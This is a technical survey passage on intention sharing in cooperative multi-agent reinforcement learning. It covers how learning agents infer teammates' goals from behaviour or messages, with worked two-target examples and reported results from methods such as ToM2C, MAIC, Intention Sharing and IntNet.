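# Intention sharing between cooperating learning agents: inferring teammates' goals from messages, and how it fails

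## Teams, private goals and messages

Intention sharing is a technique in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which several agents (programs, robots or simulated characters) learn by trial and error to act in one environment. Each agent sends its teammates messages about its goal, the steps it expects to take, and the teammate it wants for each step. The teammates use these messages to guess what the sender intends and choose actions that fit.

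The technique is useful when team members share a reward but not their knowledge. A warehouse robot that has just received an order for shelf 12 has a *private goal*, meaning one that no other robot can observe. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) uses the phrase differently. It defines a team as agents with no private goals, where "private" means selfish. That definition still allows the hidden goals discussed here.

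### The two-target example

A small example shows how much a message can be worth. There are two agents and two targets, A and B. A fair coin decides the sender's goal, and the sender goes to that target. The receiver, which cannot see the goal, also picks a target. The team earns 1 if the agents go to different targets and 0 otherwise.

Suppose first that the sender is silent, and let q be the probability that the receiver goes to B. The team succeeds with probability q if the sender's goal is A and 1 − q if it is B. The expected reward is ½q + ½(1 − q) = 0.5 for any q, so all of the receiver's strategies do equally well.

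If the sender always names its true goal, the expected reward rises to 1, because the receiver goes to the other target. Suppose instead that the message is right 90% of the time, whichever goal the sender has. By Bayes' rule, a receiver that gets "A" should believe that the goal is A with probability (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9. It therefore goes to B and succeeds 90% of the time. The same reasoning applies to "B", so the expected reward is 0.9.

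| Receiver's rule | Silence | Perfect message | Message right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to the target not named | – | 1 | 0.9 |
| Go to the target named | – | 0 | 0.1 |

As the bottom row shows, a message can be accurate without being useful. The sender and receiver must also follow the same *convention*, a mapping from messages to meanings. A receiver that reads a perfect message backwards does worse than one that ignores it.

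### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning nobody tells the agent which action was correct. The agent observes its situation, acts, and collects a numerical reward. Its *policy* π(a | h) gives the probability of each action a after a history h of observations and actions. Its *return* G is the sum of the rewards from that point on, usually with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ so that they count for less. A neural network with adjustable parameters ψ normally computes the policy, and training looks for parameters that make the expected return high. One of the simplest methods, REINFORCE, runs the current policy and then follows the gradient, the direction in which the expected return rises fastest:

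ψ ← ψ + α γᵗ G ∇ log π(a | h)

Here α is the step size and t is the time step. An action followed by a high return becomes more probable, and one followed by a return of 0 keeps the same probability. In the two-target game, the receiver can learn nothing from a silent sender because the expected return is 0.5 for every q, so its slope is zero and the updates average to zero. With a perfect message, the receiver has two probabilities to adjust, x for going to B after "A" and y for going to A after "B". The expected return is ½x + ½y, so following the gradient increases both.

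### The formal model of a team

Most work on cooperating learners uses one mathematical model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, the model consists of

- a set of agents, and a set of states with a starting distribution;
- a set of actions for each agent, and the probability of each next state given the present state and everybody's actions;
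- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations;
- a single reward function R(s, **a**) for the whole team, which depends on the state and the joint action;
- a horizon (the number of steps), a discount factor, or both.

Each agent i has a local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) that depends only on its own history. The problem is cooperative because the agents share a reward, and decentralised because each acts on its local history. In the two-target game, the state is the result of the coin toss. The sender observes it, the receiver observes nothing, and the horizon is one step.

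Communication adds messages as an input to each agent's policy. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) writes the policy as πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ, m₋ᵢ), where τᵢ is the agent's history and m₋ᵢ the messages from all the other agents. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, split each action into an environment part, which affects the next state, and a communicative part, which does not. A message therefore changes the environment only through what a receiver does with it, and it has no meaning until the agents give it one.

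Papers differ on when messages arrive, which can affect the result. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents broadcast and read messages before acting in the same time step. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), whose task also has two agents and two goals, an agent acts on the message from the previous step. The agents in *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) also act on the previous step's messages, and every message is initially set to zeros. The values of 1 and 0.9 for the one-step game assume delivery within the step. With a one-step delay, the value would return to 0.5, because the receiver would have to move before any message reached it.

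The model can also subtract a penalty from the reward for each message. With a penalty of 0.1, the team's reward using the 90% channel would be 0.8.

The same model covers teams of language models. Amato describes recent work in which an agent's observation is its prompt, its action is its complete response, the horizon is the limit on dialogue turns, and all the agents share one reward.

*A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad, 2019) gives several reasons not to let one central program decide for every agent. The number of joint actions typically grows exponentially with the number of agents. Every agent must also keep sending its local information to the centre, which privacy rules may forbid, and the whole team depends on that one unit continuing to work.

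Decentralisation makes planning harder, and Pynadath and Tambe worked out how much in terms of computational complexity. Finding the best joint policy without communication is NEXP-complete, which in effect means the work can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Amato counts about 10 to the power of 23.5 million deterministic joint policies for four agents acting over ten steps, each with four actions and five possible observations. If messages are free, instantaneous and error-free, the problem is PSPACE-complete, the same class as planning for a single agent with a partial view.

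This result rests on Pynadath and Tambe's theorem that when communication is free, no message policy beats sending one's full observation at every step. They prove it by showing that a team that shares all its observations can imitate a team using any other message policy. Each member can work out what every teammate would have sent under the other policy and act just as it would have under that policy, so full sharing does at least as well.

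Learning teams rarely meet the theorem's conditions, under which messages about intentions would seem pointless. A private goal is one more observation, and an agent's plan follows from its observations and its policy (random choices aside), so teammates who knew both could compute the plan. But sending everything is typically intractable, as Amato notes, and agents in training do not know one another's policies, which keep changing. A short message about the plan can then tell the receiver what it has no means of computing.

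### Training together, acting apart

The usual way to train such a team is centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, normally in a simulator, the algorithm may use any available information, including the hidden state and the other agents' observations. After training, each agent acts on its own history and the messages it receives. Amato traces the idea to the economic theory of teams in the 1950s and 1960s, in which one derives a solution for the whole team and then gives each member its part. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the term.

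Centralised information often enters training through a *critic*, a second network that estimates the expected return. The training rule uses the difference between the actual return and this estimate. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the policies receive local observations and messages, while the critics receive all the agents' observations.

The two-target game shows how this can help. Suppose the receiver has learned to go to the unnamed target, and the message is right 90% of the time. A critic that is given only the message predicts 0.9, so the receiver's update has a weight of +0.1 after each success and −0.9 after each failure, even though the receiver is not at fault for the failures. A critic that is also given the true goal predicts every outcome correctly, so the weight is always zero. But this example is a favourable one. Amato reports that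 centralised critics are in theory equivalent to local ones under mild assumptions, often perform about the same, and can make the updates noisier because they bring in information that the acting agent lacks.

### What an intention contains

"What an agent means to do" is too vague a definition of intention to train on. *Towards Collaborative Intelligence* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduces the ReMALIS framework for teams of language-model agents, writes the intention of agent i as a record with four parts, (γᵢ, Σᵢ, πᵢ, δᵢ). Here γ and π do not have their usual meanings of the discount factor and the policy that selects actions.

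One of their scenarios is traffic control, in which different agents watch vehicle counts, road conditions and signal timings. Suppose the agent that watches vehicle counts finds a long queue at a junction. Its record might look like this (the entries and probabilities are made up for illustration):

| Part | Meaning | The vehicle-count agent |
|---|---|---|
| γ | Current goal | Clear the queue at the junction |
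| Σ | Set of related sub-goals | Lengthen the green phase; divert cars to a parallel street; keep a lane open for an ambulance |
| π(σ) | Probability that sub-goal σ comes next | 0.7; 0.2; 0.1 |
| δ(σ) | Teammate wanted for sub-goal σ | Signal-timing agent; road-condition agent; emergency-routing agent |

Given these probabilities, if the agent sends only its most likely next sub-goal, a teammate who relies on that message will be wrong three times in ten. This would happen even over a flawless link, because the sender has not yet settled on its next sub-goal. The last row, the *assignment*, is only what the agent wants, since nothing in the record shows that the signal-timing agent has agreed to it.

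In the two-target game, one binary symbol conveys the sender's whole intention, because everything in the record follows from the sender's goal. A sender with goal A has the sub-goals "cover A" and "cover B", will certainly do "cover A" next, and wants the receiver to do "cover B".

In richer tasks, it matters which part the sender transmits. Cope and McBurney describe a grid in which a speaker knows where a listener has to go. If the speaker names the destination, it needs 25 different messages, one for each tile, and the listener can take any of the equally short routes. If it names only the next move, it needs four messages, but each one fits only routes that start with that move.

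The receiving agent i's *belief* is its probability distribution over the possible intentions of teammate j after a message from j. Qiu and colleagues write this as bᵢ(Iⱼ | mᵢⱼ). The 0.9 from Bayes' rule above is a belief in this sense. The *channel* is everything between the sender's intention and the receiver's use of it: the network that writes the messages, the link, and the network that reads them.

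### From joint intentions to learned messages

Researchers asked what information teammates owe one another long before agents learned their own messages. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) starts with two drivers in convoy, one of whom leads until the other knows the way home. Each intends to do his part and knows that the other does too. This is not enough, because a leader who realises that he does not know where the follower lives has to give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. Goodwill does not help much either, because a follower who sees the leader make a turn may wrongly conclude that the leader is lost and make other plans.

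Their remedy is the *joint persistent goal*. Two agents have one when they mutually believe that the goal is not yet achieved, mutually believe that both want it, and remain committed to it until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing. A member who privately discovers that one of these last three conditions holds may stop working on the goal, but is then committed to letting the team know. Communication thus follows from the definition of acting together. The account assumes that the team can always reach mutual belief eventually, and it leaves aside the case where communication is impossible. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) presented the argument in a philosophy journal, contrasting a convoy with ordinary traffic, which is coordinated but is not teamwork.

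Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, focus on the plan. Their theory, SharedPlans, requires a group to have a mutually believed, though possibly incomplete, recipe for the task. Its members must intend that the whole action be done and that their partners succeed at their parts, and there must be individual or joint plans for those parts. Their main example is a dinner: Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know how Dan layers his lasagna, but she does need to know if he wants the same pan at the same time. The sub-goals and assignments of the four-part record have clear counterparts in this theory, but the record lacks the agreement, since Grosz and Kraus require the group to have ways of deciding who does what.

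In 1997 Milind Tambe built these theories into working software called STEAM, described in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*. STEAM agents form a joint intention for each step that needs the whole team, and another to replan when a step proves unachievable. Pynadath and Tambe later compared STEAM with the optimal policy and found that it tended to communicate more than necessary. They also objected that joint intentions theory prescribes mutual belief without accounting for the effort of attaining it.

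The designers of all these systems decided what the messages meant, but a separate line of research let meanings emerge as agents learned to communicate. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe a 1998 simulation by Batali in which a sender network encoded the meaning of a simple phrase as a string of characters and a receiver network had to recover it. Such simulations used simple, largely hand-crafted agents. Starting with work by Jakob Foerster and colleagues in 2016, deep networks learned to write and read messages as part of learning a task. Joint commitment requires the driver in Levesque and colleagues' convoy to report that the goal is dead, but a trained network will do so only if such reports raised the team's return during training.

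## Deciding whether a goal must be sent or can be read from behaviour

A communication channel needs extra networks and training, and sending messages may use limited resources. A team can do without one if its members can infer a teammate's private goal from its behaviour. For example, when a robot turns into the aisle for shelf 12, its teammates can already infer much of its order.

### Inverse planning

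Planning starts from a goal and produces actions. *Inverse planning* starts from the actions. It asks how probable they would be under each possible goal, then applies Bayes' rule. Cognitive scientists developed the idea to explain how people understand one another. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, write the probability of an action a in state s, given goal g, as

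P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(Q_g(s, a) / T)

where Q_g(s, a) is minus the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches g and begins with a. The temperature T sets how often the agent strays from a cheapest plan. The belief after t actions is then

P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

Suppose the two-target game is played on a grid. Target A is three squares up and three to the left of the sender's starting square, B is three up and three to the right, and T is 1. A step up is equally probable under both goals, so after three such steps the receiver's belief in A is still 0.5. If the sender then steps left, that step is on a shortest route to A but adds two steps to the trip to B, so it is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable under A. The belief in A rises to 7.4 / 8.4 = 0.88, and a second step left raises it to 0.98.

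Inferring a teammate's goal from behaviour requires a list of possible goals and a reasonably accurate model of how the teammate plans. Ying and colleagues found that the inference can go wrong when a person stands idle for a few steps.

### Learning to infer goals

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the planner with the agent's own policy. Their method, Self-Other Modelling, estimates the other player's goal by looking for one that would have led the agent itself to make the same move. The policy network takes the state, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal. The agent runs this network from the other player's position, with the two goals swapped, and compares the output with the move that player made. It then adjusts the guess, but not the network's weights, to make that move more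 probable.

Their Coin game shows how much it helps to infer a partner's goal. Two agents on an 8 × 8 grid each have a private colour and take ten steps each. Their shared reward is the sum of the squared coin counts for the two agents' colours, minus the squared count for the third colour. An agent that doesn't know its partner's colour therefore cannot tell which of the other two colours adds to the reward and which reduces it. Agents that received the partner's true goal as an input collected as many coins of the partner's colour as of their own. Agents with no model of the partner collected its colour no more often than the penalised one. Agents using Self-Other Modelling performed between these two groups. Two other baselines learned to predict the partner's next move with about 50% accuracy, but never learned to distinguish the partner's colour from the penalised one.

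Across three games, the agents identified the right goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes. In the Coin game, 80% of their correct identifications came within five steps. They usually took longer in the harder Door game, where one agent has to work out which of five doors is its partner's and stand on the switch that holds it open. Raileanu and colleagues attribute the agents' smaller advantage over the baselines in that game partly to this delay.

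Self-Other Modelling assumes that the other player behaves as the agent itself would. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) avoids this assumption by training a separate observer on many different agents. Its character network summarises an agent's past episodes, its mental-state network summarises the current episode so far, and a prediction network uses both to forecast the agent's next action and the object it will eventually take. In mazes with four objects, a few isolated moves from earlier episodes were enough to improve the forecasts. The observer also learned to allow for an agent acting on a false belief about the layout after objects swapped places out of the agent's sight. But the observer saw the whole maze and only made predictions, so the experiments don't show whether its predictions would help a team. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams,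 with one model that predicts several types of teammate from the viewpoints of different observers.

### Recent teams without messages

How much a teammate model helps depends on what the agent can already see. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, measured this in a foraging game where two agents may want different fruits and some fruits take both agents to collect. The learning agent receives a noisy cue to its teammate's goals. Adding a component that learns to predict the teammate's actions raised the average return by 5.5% when the cue was nearly noise-free, by 95.2% when it was very noisy, and by 142.6% when there was no cue. These percentages compare agents with and without the component at the same noise level, so they don't measure how close inference came to knowing the goal. In a simpler game where agents walk to corners,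 the component made no visible difference.

Only one agent learns in that study, whereas *Think How Your Teammates Think* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) trains the whole team with a method called AIM. Each agent estimates what a teammate perceives by redrawing its own observation from that teammate's position. It combines this estimate with a learned summary of the teammate's likely behaviour to predict the teammate's action, and then uses only the summaries of the teammates it has modelled best. The true actions correct these predictions during training, but in play the agent relies on its own observations. On two of the hardest maps in a set of StarCraft battles, AIM won 58.7% and 67.6% of games, while QMIX, a standard method without messages, won none. On maps that call for a division of labour, AIM also beat two methods that do send messages. However, the units in these battles all share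 the goal of defeating the same enemy and cannot see one another's view or next move, so the results are better evidence about inferring plans than about inferring private goals.

In *Dreaming of Others*, Leroy-Stone (2026) proposes putting the teammate model inside a learned simulator of the environment, so that an agent could practise with imagined partners. The paper reports no experiments.

Inference can also fail when no agent has a private goal. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of identical language-model agents that choose targets simultaneously without messages. Some targets require all the agents at once, and others only one. Agents prompted to predict their partner's choice were right more than 90% of the time when they had to converge, but only about 30% of the time when they had to split up. Each agent's prediction repeats its own reasoning,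 so if both expect the other to take the left ball, both go right and collide. Choosing at random only partly helps, because two agents that draw independently from the same distribution over K targets pick different ones with probability at most 1 − 1/K, which is one half for two targets.

These agents lack only a rule for who goes where, so disclosing their goals would not help. Yuan and colleagues had each agent divide the work based on the visible scene and take the share that matched its public role, such as leader or follower. This raised the success rate from 71.1% with partner prediction to 99.6%, still without messages.

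### Adding instructions to actions

Ying and colleagues measured how much a message helps observers infer a team's goal when they can also see its actions. A human and a robot cooperate in a maze to help the human reach one of four gems. The robot can fetch keys and open doors but cannot pick up gems. In each of 20 scenes, the human gives one instruction at the start, such as a request to unlock the blue door. The researchers showed the scenes to 120 people, half of whom also read the instructions, and asked them at several points which gems the team might be trying to reach.

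Their Bayesian model treats the instruction as one more piece of evidence. For each gem it plans a route and picks out the steps the robot would have to perform. GPT-3 then supplies the probability of the instruction's wording given those steps. The model's beliefs correlated with people's at R = 0.965 with instructions (the 0.96 of the abstract) and 0.925 without. These figures mean that the model judges as people do. The probability placed on the correct gem is a better guide to accuracy:

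| Observer | Before any action | Midway | At the last judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, actions only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| People, actions and instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Model, actions only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Model, actions and instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The instruction roughly doubled people's confidence in the right gem before anyone moved, but made almost no difference by the end. It also made their ratings more similar, reducing the standard deviation from 0.188 to 0.150. The instruction rarely identified the gem by itself, because a blue door may have two gems behind it, and people needed the later actions to tell which one was the goal. Nobody in the study acted on these beliefs, so it measures how much a message increases certainty but not how much it increases reward.

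### ToM2C: infer first, then send the inference

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *ToM2C*, did measure reward, with agents that both infer and communicate. Their main task has four rotating sensors that try to keep five moving targets in view. The reward is the share of targets covered. Each round of decisions goes as follows:

1. A sensor encodes the targets it can see.
2. From each teammate's position and orientation, it estimates which targets that teammate can see.
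3. It estimates the probability that the teammate will choose each target.
4. A further network decides which teammates to contact. The message to a teammate is the sender's estimate of *that teammate's* choices.
5. Each sensor picks its own targets, using what it saw, what it inferred and what it received. A simple rule then turns the sensor towards them for the next ten steps.

The message is thus about the receiver's goals, not the sender's. It is closest to the assignment in Qiu and colleagues' four-part record, since the receiver can treat it as a suggestion. In one episode, sensor D could no longer cover targets 1, 2 and 4 together. After receiving a message from sensor A, it inferred that A would take 1 and 2, and kept only target 4.

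During training, the teammates' real choices serve as labels for step 3. The inference network stays frozen while the policy learns and is trained afterwards, because if both learned at once, each would have to keep adjusting to changes in the other. The researchers also compare each receiver's decision with and without the messages it receives, and train the senders to drop links that have little effect on that decision.

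| Team | Infers teammates' goals | Sends messages | Targets covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | No | No | 38.4% |
| MAPPO | No | No | 66.9% |
| ToM2C without inference | No | Yes | 67.7% |
| TarMAC | No | Yes, to everyone | 70.6% |
| ToM2C without messages | Yes | No | 71.6% |
| Full ToM2C | Yes | Yes | 75.4% |

Removing both goal inference and messages from ToM2C leaves A2C, a general-purpose algorithm. Inference adds 33 points over A2C but fewer than 5 over MAPPO, a stronger algorithm designed for teams, so how useful it appears depends on the baseline. Messages add 3.8 points on top of inference. Goal inference was right 80.2% of the time, against 50.1% for random guesses, so there were still errors for messages to correct. ToM2C sent less than a tenth of TarMAC's message volume. No run gave the sensors their teammates' true choices, so the closest thing to an upper bound is a search procedure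 that sees the whole scene, which reached about 80% coverage.

In a second task, seven agents spread out over seven landmarks. ToM2C scored −0.79, against −2.47 for MAPPO and −0.61 for HiT-MAC, which has a central coordinator. This comparison is weaker evidence because ToM2C and HiT-MAC used a ready-made movement rule, while the other methods had to learn to move.

### Actions that double as signals

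A sender without a channel can still choose actions that make its goal easy to infer. In the grid example, the sender could go left first and then up. The route to A is still six steps long, but the receiver's belief that the goal is A reaches 0.88 after the first step instead of the fourth.

That signal works because a step left already suits one goal better than the other. *Learning to Construct Implicit Communication Channel* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead assigns meanings to actions by convention. It uses "scouting" actions, which reveal information and otherwise change the environment little or in a uniform way. Hints in the cooperative card game Hanabi are an example. Players see everyone's cards but their own, and a hint tells a player which of their cards have a certain colour or number. If all players share a code, the choice of hint can carry a second message. Under the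 Implicit Channel Protocol, an agent picks a message and uses a fixed map to turn it into a scouting action, and the others reverse the map to recover the message.

One action can carry a different message to each teammate. Suppose there are eight possible messages, numbered 0 to 7, and the sender wants to send 2 to Ben and 6 to Cara. Its action encodes the sum modulo 8, which is 0. Ben can see Cara's cards, so he uses the sender's rule to work out that her message is 6. He subtracts 6 from 0, modulo 8, and gets 2.

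With this method, four-player teams averaged 24.91 out of 25 at Hanabi, against 23.81 for the best earlier learning algorithm and 19.13 for one based on theory of mind. The scores come from the best of several training runs. In a grid game where agents see everyone's goal except their own, a simpler version with a randomly chosen map scored 2.17 times as much as its baselines. The protocol needs no separate link, but every agent must still be able to see the actions and hold the same map.

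### Comparing three returns

A team's designer can decide whether to build a channel for sending goals by training the same agents under three conditions. Under silence, the agents have neither messages nor a teammate model. Under inference, they estimate their teammates' goals from actions. Under disclosure, each agent receives its teammates' true goals as an input, as in the Coin game. The difference in performance between disclosure and silence is the value of knowing the goals. If it is near zero, the team is not limited by a lack of information about goals. The difference between disclosure and inference is the most that a channel for goals can add to what agents gain from inference.

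In the grid example, the result depends on when the receiver has to commit. The table is for a sender that moves up three times and then left.

| The receiver must choose | Silence | Inference | Disclosure | Most a channel can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sender turns | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After one step left | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 |
| After two steps left | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 |

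If sending a message reduces reward by 0.1, a perfect channel gives a clear net gain in the first row, a very small one in the second and a net loss in the third.

A channel is therefore most useful when agents must commit early, as Ying and colleagues' figures for the start of each scene suggest, or when the routes to different goals look alike until late. The Door game seems a good candidate, though Raileanu and colleagues did not try messages there. A channel is also useful when teammates are out of sight, since an agent can't infer goals from behaviour it can't see. But losing sight of teammates does not always matter much. When Wang and colleagues hid distant sensors from one another and cut both inference and messages between them, coverage fell only from 75.4% to 74.7%.

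The silent team has to be strong, because a weak baseline makes later methods look better than they are, as A2C does in the ToM2C table. Agents that train together may also have learned to signal through their moves, in which case the "silent" return already includes some communication. Disclosing goals gives an upper bound only for messages about goals. Yuan and colleagues' agents had no goals to disclose and still collided, so a team like theirs should first try public roles, and then messages about who will do what.

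## Choosing what a message says about the sender's plan

Once a designer has decided to build a channel, the next choice is what the sender should put into it. In the grid example, suppose that the sender makes its three upward moves before turning left to A or right to B. It could send any of these:

| Message | In the grid example | What the receiver gains | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
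| Current observation | The sender's position and its goal | Everything the sender knows | Long, and the receiver has to work out the plan |
| Next action | "Up" | A definite move to plan around | The same for both goals until the fourth move |
| Goal or sub-goal | "A" | The destination | Does not give the route; both agents need the same list of goals |
| Requested assignment | "You take B" | Something to do, with no inference needed | The sender must know what the receiver is able to do |
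| Forecast | The next H moves | Route and timing | Has to cover four moves to reveal the goal, and may be wrong |

Naming the goal works best here because one binary symbol is enough. But if the sender could take any of the 20 shortest routes to A and the agents had to avoid colliding, the receiver would also need to know the route. The sender could provide it by forecasting all six moves, using two bits per move.

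Most learned channels carry observations. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) divides them into two main groups. In the first, agents broadcast the hidden states of their networks, internal summaries of what they have observed. In the second, an attention mechanism (a set of learned weights) filters the messages and directs them to particular teammates. A hidden state may contain traces of the sender's plan, but the design does not require it to.

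*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds such a requirement. During training, an extra network q tries to predict the sender's action a from its message m, and the training raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two:

I(A; M) ≥ H(A) + E[log q(a | m)]

The entropy H(A) measures how unpredictable the action is without the message. The better q predicts the action from the message, the more information about the action the message must contain. The agents discard q after training.

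Messages about sub-goals can be much simpler. In *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (2023), one type of agent fills in sentence templates about its progress, its current sub-goal and the objects it has just seen. It announces a sub-goal only when its planner switches to a new one, and its teammates then avoid that sub-goal. Such messages are infrequent and readable, but someone has to define the sub-goals in advance.

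### Messages that steer the receiver

An assignment differs from the other four options because it is meant to change the receiver's decision, not to describe the sender's situation. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Incentive Communication via Decentralized Teammate Modeling*, took this idea further with a method called MAIC. Its messages are numbers that the receiver adds directly to its *action values*, its estimates of the return that each action would bring. Agent i writes a message to agent j as follows:

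1. From its own history τᵢ, it builds a model of j, in the form of a probability distribution over a vector zᵢⱼ. Training makes this vector informative about j's next action.
2. From τᵢ and a sample of zᵢⱼ, a network computes vᵢⱼ, which has one number for each action that j could take.
3. A second calculation gives a weight αᵢⱼ for each teammate. The weights add up to 1, and training pushes them to concentrate on a few teammates.
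4. The message is mᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼvᵢⱼ, and the receiver adds up all the messages it gets:

Qⱼ(τⱼ, ·) = Qⱼˡᵒᶜ(τⱼ, ·) + Σᵢ mᵢⱼ

In the two-target game, the receiver's own values would be 0.5 for each target. A message of −0.4 for A and +0.4 for B changes them to 0.1 and 0.9, so the receiver goes to B without learning the sender's goal.

MAIC did well in tasks that need close coordination. In one task, three agents must reach a goal at the same moment, though each sees only its own position. MAIC solved it, while QMIX, whose agents send no messages, almost always failed. Across 13 StarCraft maps, MAIC's average win rate ended nearly 20% above those of the other methods. On one very hard map, removing 90% of its messages, starting with the weakest, lowered its win rate only from 96.7% to 96.5%.

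These results do not show that steering is better than reporting, because the benefit seems to come from tailoring each message to its receiver. TMC, an earlier method, also adds messages to action values, but it broadcasts the same message to everyone, and it finished close to QMIX. MAIC without its teammate models also did about as well as QMIX, while giving QMIX as many parameters as MAIC did not help. Tailoring requires a model of every teammate, which Yuan, Wang and colleagues expect to become impractical with hundreds of agents. A steering message is also hard to check, because it contains no prediction about the sender to compare with later behaviour.

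### How Intention Sharing works

Kim, Park and Sung (2021), in *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, chose the last option in the table, the forecast. They compare it to a car's turn signal, which shows what the driver is about to do and not what the driver can see. In their method, Intention Sharing, each agent makes an *imagined trajectory*, a short forecast of its own future observations and actions, and compresses it into a message. At time t, agent i has its observation oₜ, its action aₜ and the messages mₜ₋₁ sent at the previous step. It then does the following:

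1. It predicts its teammates' actions from its own observation:

   â⁻ⁱₜ = fₐ(oₜ)

2. It predicts its next observation. The network fₒ estimates only the change, which reduces errors early in training:

   ôₜ₊₁ = oₜ + fₒ(oₜ, aₜ, â⁻ⁱₜ)

3. It applies its current policy to the predicted observation to get its own next action:

   âₜ₊₁ = π(ôₜ₊₁, mₜ₋₁)

4. It repeats these predictions until the trajectory has H steps, each consisting of an observation and an action:

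   τ = (τₜ, τ̂ₜ₊₁, …, τ̂ₜ₊H₋₁)

5. It gives each step h = 1, …, H a weight. The received messages supply a query q = W_Q mₜ₋₁, and each step of the trajectory supplies a key kₕ = W_K τ̂ₜ₊ₕ₋₁:

   αₕ = exp(q·kₕ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

6. It sends the weighted sum of the steps, where vₕ = W_V τ̂ₜ₊ₕ₋₁:

   mₜ = Σₕ αₕvₕ

The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned, and d is the length of the query. The first step of the trajectory is real, so H = 5 covers the present step and four predicted steps. The agent uses the same received messages throughout the forecast, because Kim and colleagues found that predicting future messages introduced larger errors.

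Because the received messages serve as the query, the weights can depend on what the teammates have sent. If a teammate seems to be heading for the same place, the sender can put more weight on the step when it expects to arrive. The final message is only three to five numbers long, depending on the task. It summarizes the plan rather than listing moves, and the receivers have to learn how to interpret it.

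### What the experiments show

Kim and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, averaging each result over ten random seeds:

- In predator-prey, two, three or four agents try to capture nine stationary prey. With four predators, it takes two to make a capture.
- In cooperative navigation, each of three agents has to reach its own landmark without colliding.
- In traffic junction, three or four cars cross a junction on routes that the other cars cannot observe.

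The researchers built every method on the same learning algorithm, MADDPG, which does not include messages. Intention Sharing performed best overall. Sending the raw observation and action worked no better than sending no messages, which the researchers attribute to messages arriving one step late. DIAL, TarMAC and ATOC, which learn to encode past and present observations, did better than sending no messages in most cases, but not with four predators, which have to spread out in pairs. Intention Sharing achieved the coordination required in that case.

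An agent that forecasts might do better only because the forecast improves its own decisions. To check this, the researchers trained agents that used their imagined trajectories as an extra input but sent nothing. Intention Sharing beat these agents with two and three predators. There is no such comparison for four predators, where sending forecasts had the clearest advantage over sending observations.

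Another test replaced the learned weights with equal ones, so that the message was the plain average of the steps. With four predators, the team then learned faster than a silent team but ended up no better. In the three-car junction, the average still improved both learning speed and the final result. The four predators therefore needed a way to emphasise the right steps, in addition to forecasting, to improve their final result.

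The average weights after training, for three predators and H = 5, were:

| What the agents can see | Present | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Only nearby teammates | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

On average, agents with a full view give the farthest step about what equal weighting would give it (0.20), although Kim and colleagues emphasise that these agents rely mainly on the present and the farthest step. The weights also change within an episode, which the averages don't show. In one example, an agent put the most weight on the step at which it expected to reach a prey.

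A more recent system sends probabilities instead of a summary vector. In *IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026), simulated self-driving vehicles first exchange encoded observations and the action probabilities they used at the last step. Each vehicle then predicts its own future observations, computes its action probabilities for each of the next H steps, and sends those. The percentage of test episodes in which every connected vehicle arrived safely was:

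| Method | Highway | Intersection | Lane merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 62.6% | 65.3% | 10.3% |
| MAGIC, which shares encoded observations | 77.6% | 75.4% | 66.1% |
| IntNet | 97.1% | 89.7% | 93.2% |

IntNet's largest improvement over MAGIC was in lane merging, where vehicles depend most on one another's next moves. The table does not show how much the forecasts contribute, because IntNet also differs from MAGIC in its network and its two rounds of messages, and Parada and colleagues report no version of IntNet without the forecasts. In a separate test, IntNet's scheduler, which controls who sends to whom, cut the links between vehicles to 41% of the possible number without reducing success.

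### When each plan depends on the others

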